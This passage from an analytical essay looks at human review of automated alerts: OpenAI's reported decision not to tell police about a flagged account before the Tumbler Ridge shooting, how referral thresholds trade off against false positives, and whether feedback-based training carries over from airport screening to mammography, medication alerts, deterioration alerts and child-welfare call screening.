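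Other details are less certain. Castanet relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that an automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* (Israel National News), which also draws on the Journal, adds that some of them urged the company to call. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that British Columbia has since sued the company as well.

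OpenAI says it found the account, and that its staff agreed it broke the rules and banned it. By that description, the tool did not miss the case and reviewers did not dismiss a correct flag. The dispute is about the next decision, whether the danger was great enough to tell the police. If the lawsuits' allegations are true, the case resembles an arbitrator overruling a reader who wanted to recall a patient. Better detection would not have changed the outcome, whether OpenAI's version or the lawsuits' is correct.

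The shooting also doesn't prove the threshold was wrong, because a threshold has to suit all the cases it applies to. Suppose 2,000 accounts a year contain similar material and one of their users later attacks someone. Referring every account would alert the police to the attacker, but also to 1,999 people who would not attack anyone. According to Israel National News, OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. Judging OpenAI's threshold would require knowing how many such accounts it reviews, how many it refers and what happens afterwards.

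OpenAI's staff and the police also had different information. The staff could read the conversations but presumably did not know that the police had visited the suspect's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. The call workers in Allegheny County could check a doubtful score against the family's records, but a company reviewing an account generally has no such information about the user's life outside the service.

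### Feedback and the transfer of training

Results from one setting are most likely to apply to another if reviewers in both can learn the correct answers equally quickly and with equal certainty. In threat image projection, a screener who misses an artificial knife finds out immediately, and the answer is certain. A mammography course can provide feedback that is almost as fast and certain, but routine screening can't. Large gains from airport training are therefore a reason to try immediate feedback in a mammography course, but not to expect radiologists to learn as much from ordinary work.

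Even in a course, the gains from training may be smaller in mammography than in airport screening. A screener who has learned what a certain weapon looks like in an X-ray image can recognise the same weapon in another bag, but two cancers of the same type may look less alike.

For medication alerts, trainers would have to get most of the correct answers from experts, because wrongly overriding an alert often does no visible harm, and when a patient does become ill, the illness may have other causes. A course could use pharmacists' judgments, but these vary between studies. Doctors might then learn to agree with a particular group of pharmacists without preventing more harm, much as happened with the radiologists trained on the BI-RADS scale.

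Deterioration alerts pose a different problem because the response can change the patient's outcome. If a nurse acts on an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the nurse may have prevented the deterioration. Trainers can partly avoid this problem by using records from before the hospital introduced alerts. Escobar and colleagues' comparison group includes thousands of patients who would have triggered an alert but whose care teams received none, although doctors still gave them usual care.

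Feedback is least certain when reviewers have to predict what people will do. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where the truth could in principle be known at the time, from predictions of future behaviour, where even the best reviewer will sometimes be wrong. A call worker may correctly judge that a family is at low risk, and a child may still come to harm. If the worker learns only about that child, they may conclude that they should investigate every family.

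Reviewers could learn from such outcomes if they saw enough of them, but that would take a long time. Suppose the chance of a serious problem is 10% for families with one pattern of past referrals and 20% for families with another. By the earlier formula for trial size, someone would need complete outcomes for about 196 families of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A call worker is unlikely to see that many, remember them accurately and hear what happened to all of them, including those nobody investigated. A summary of outcomes across the county would probably teach call workers more than feedback on their own cases.
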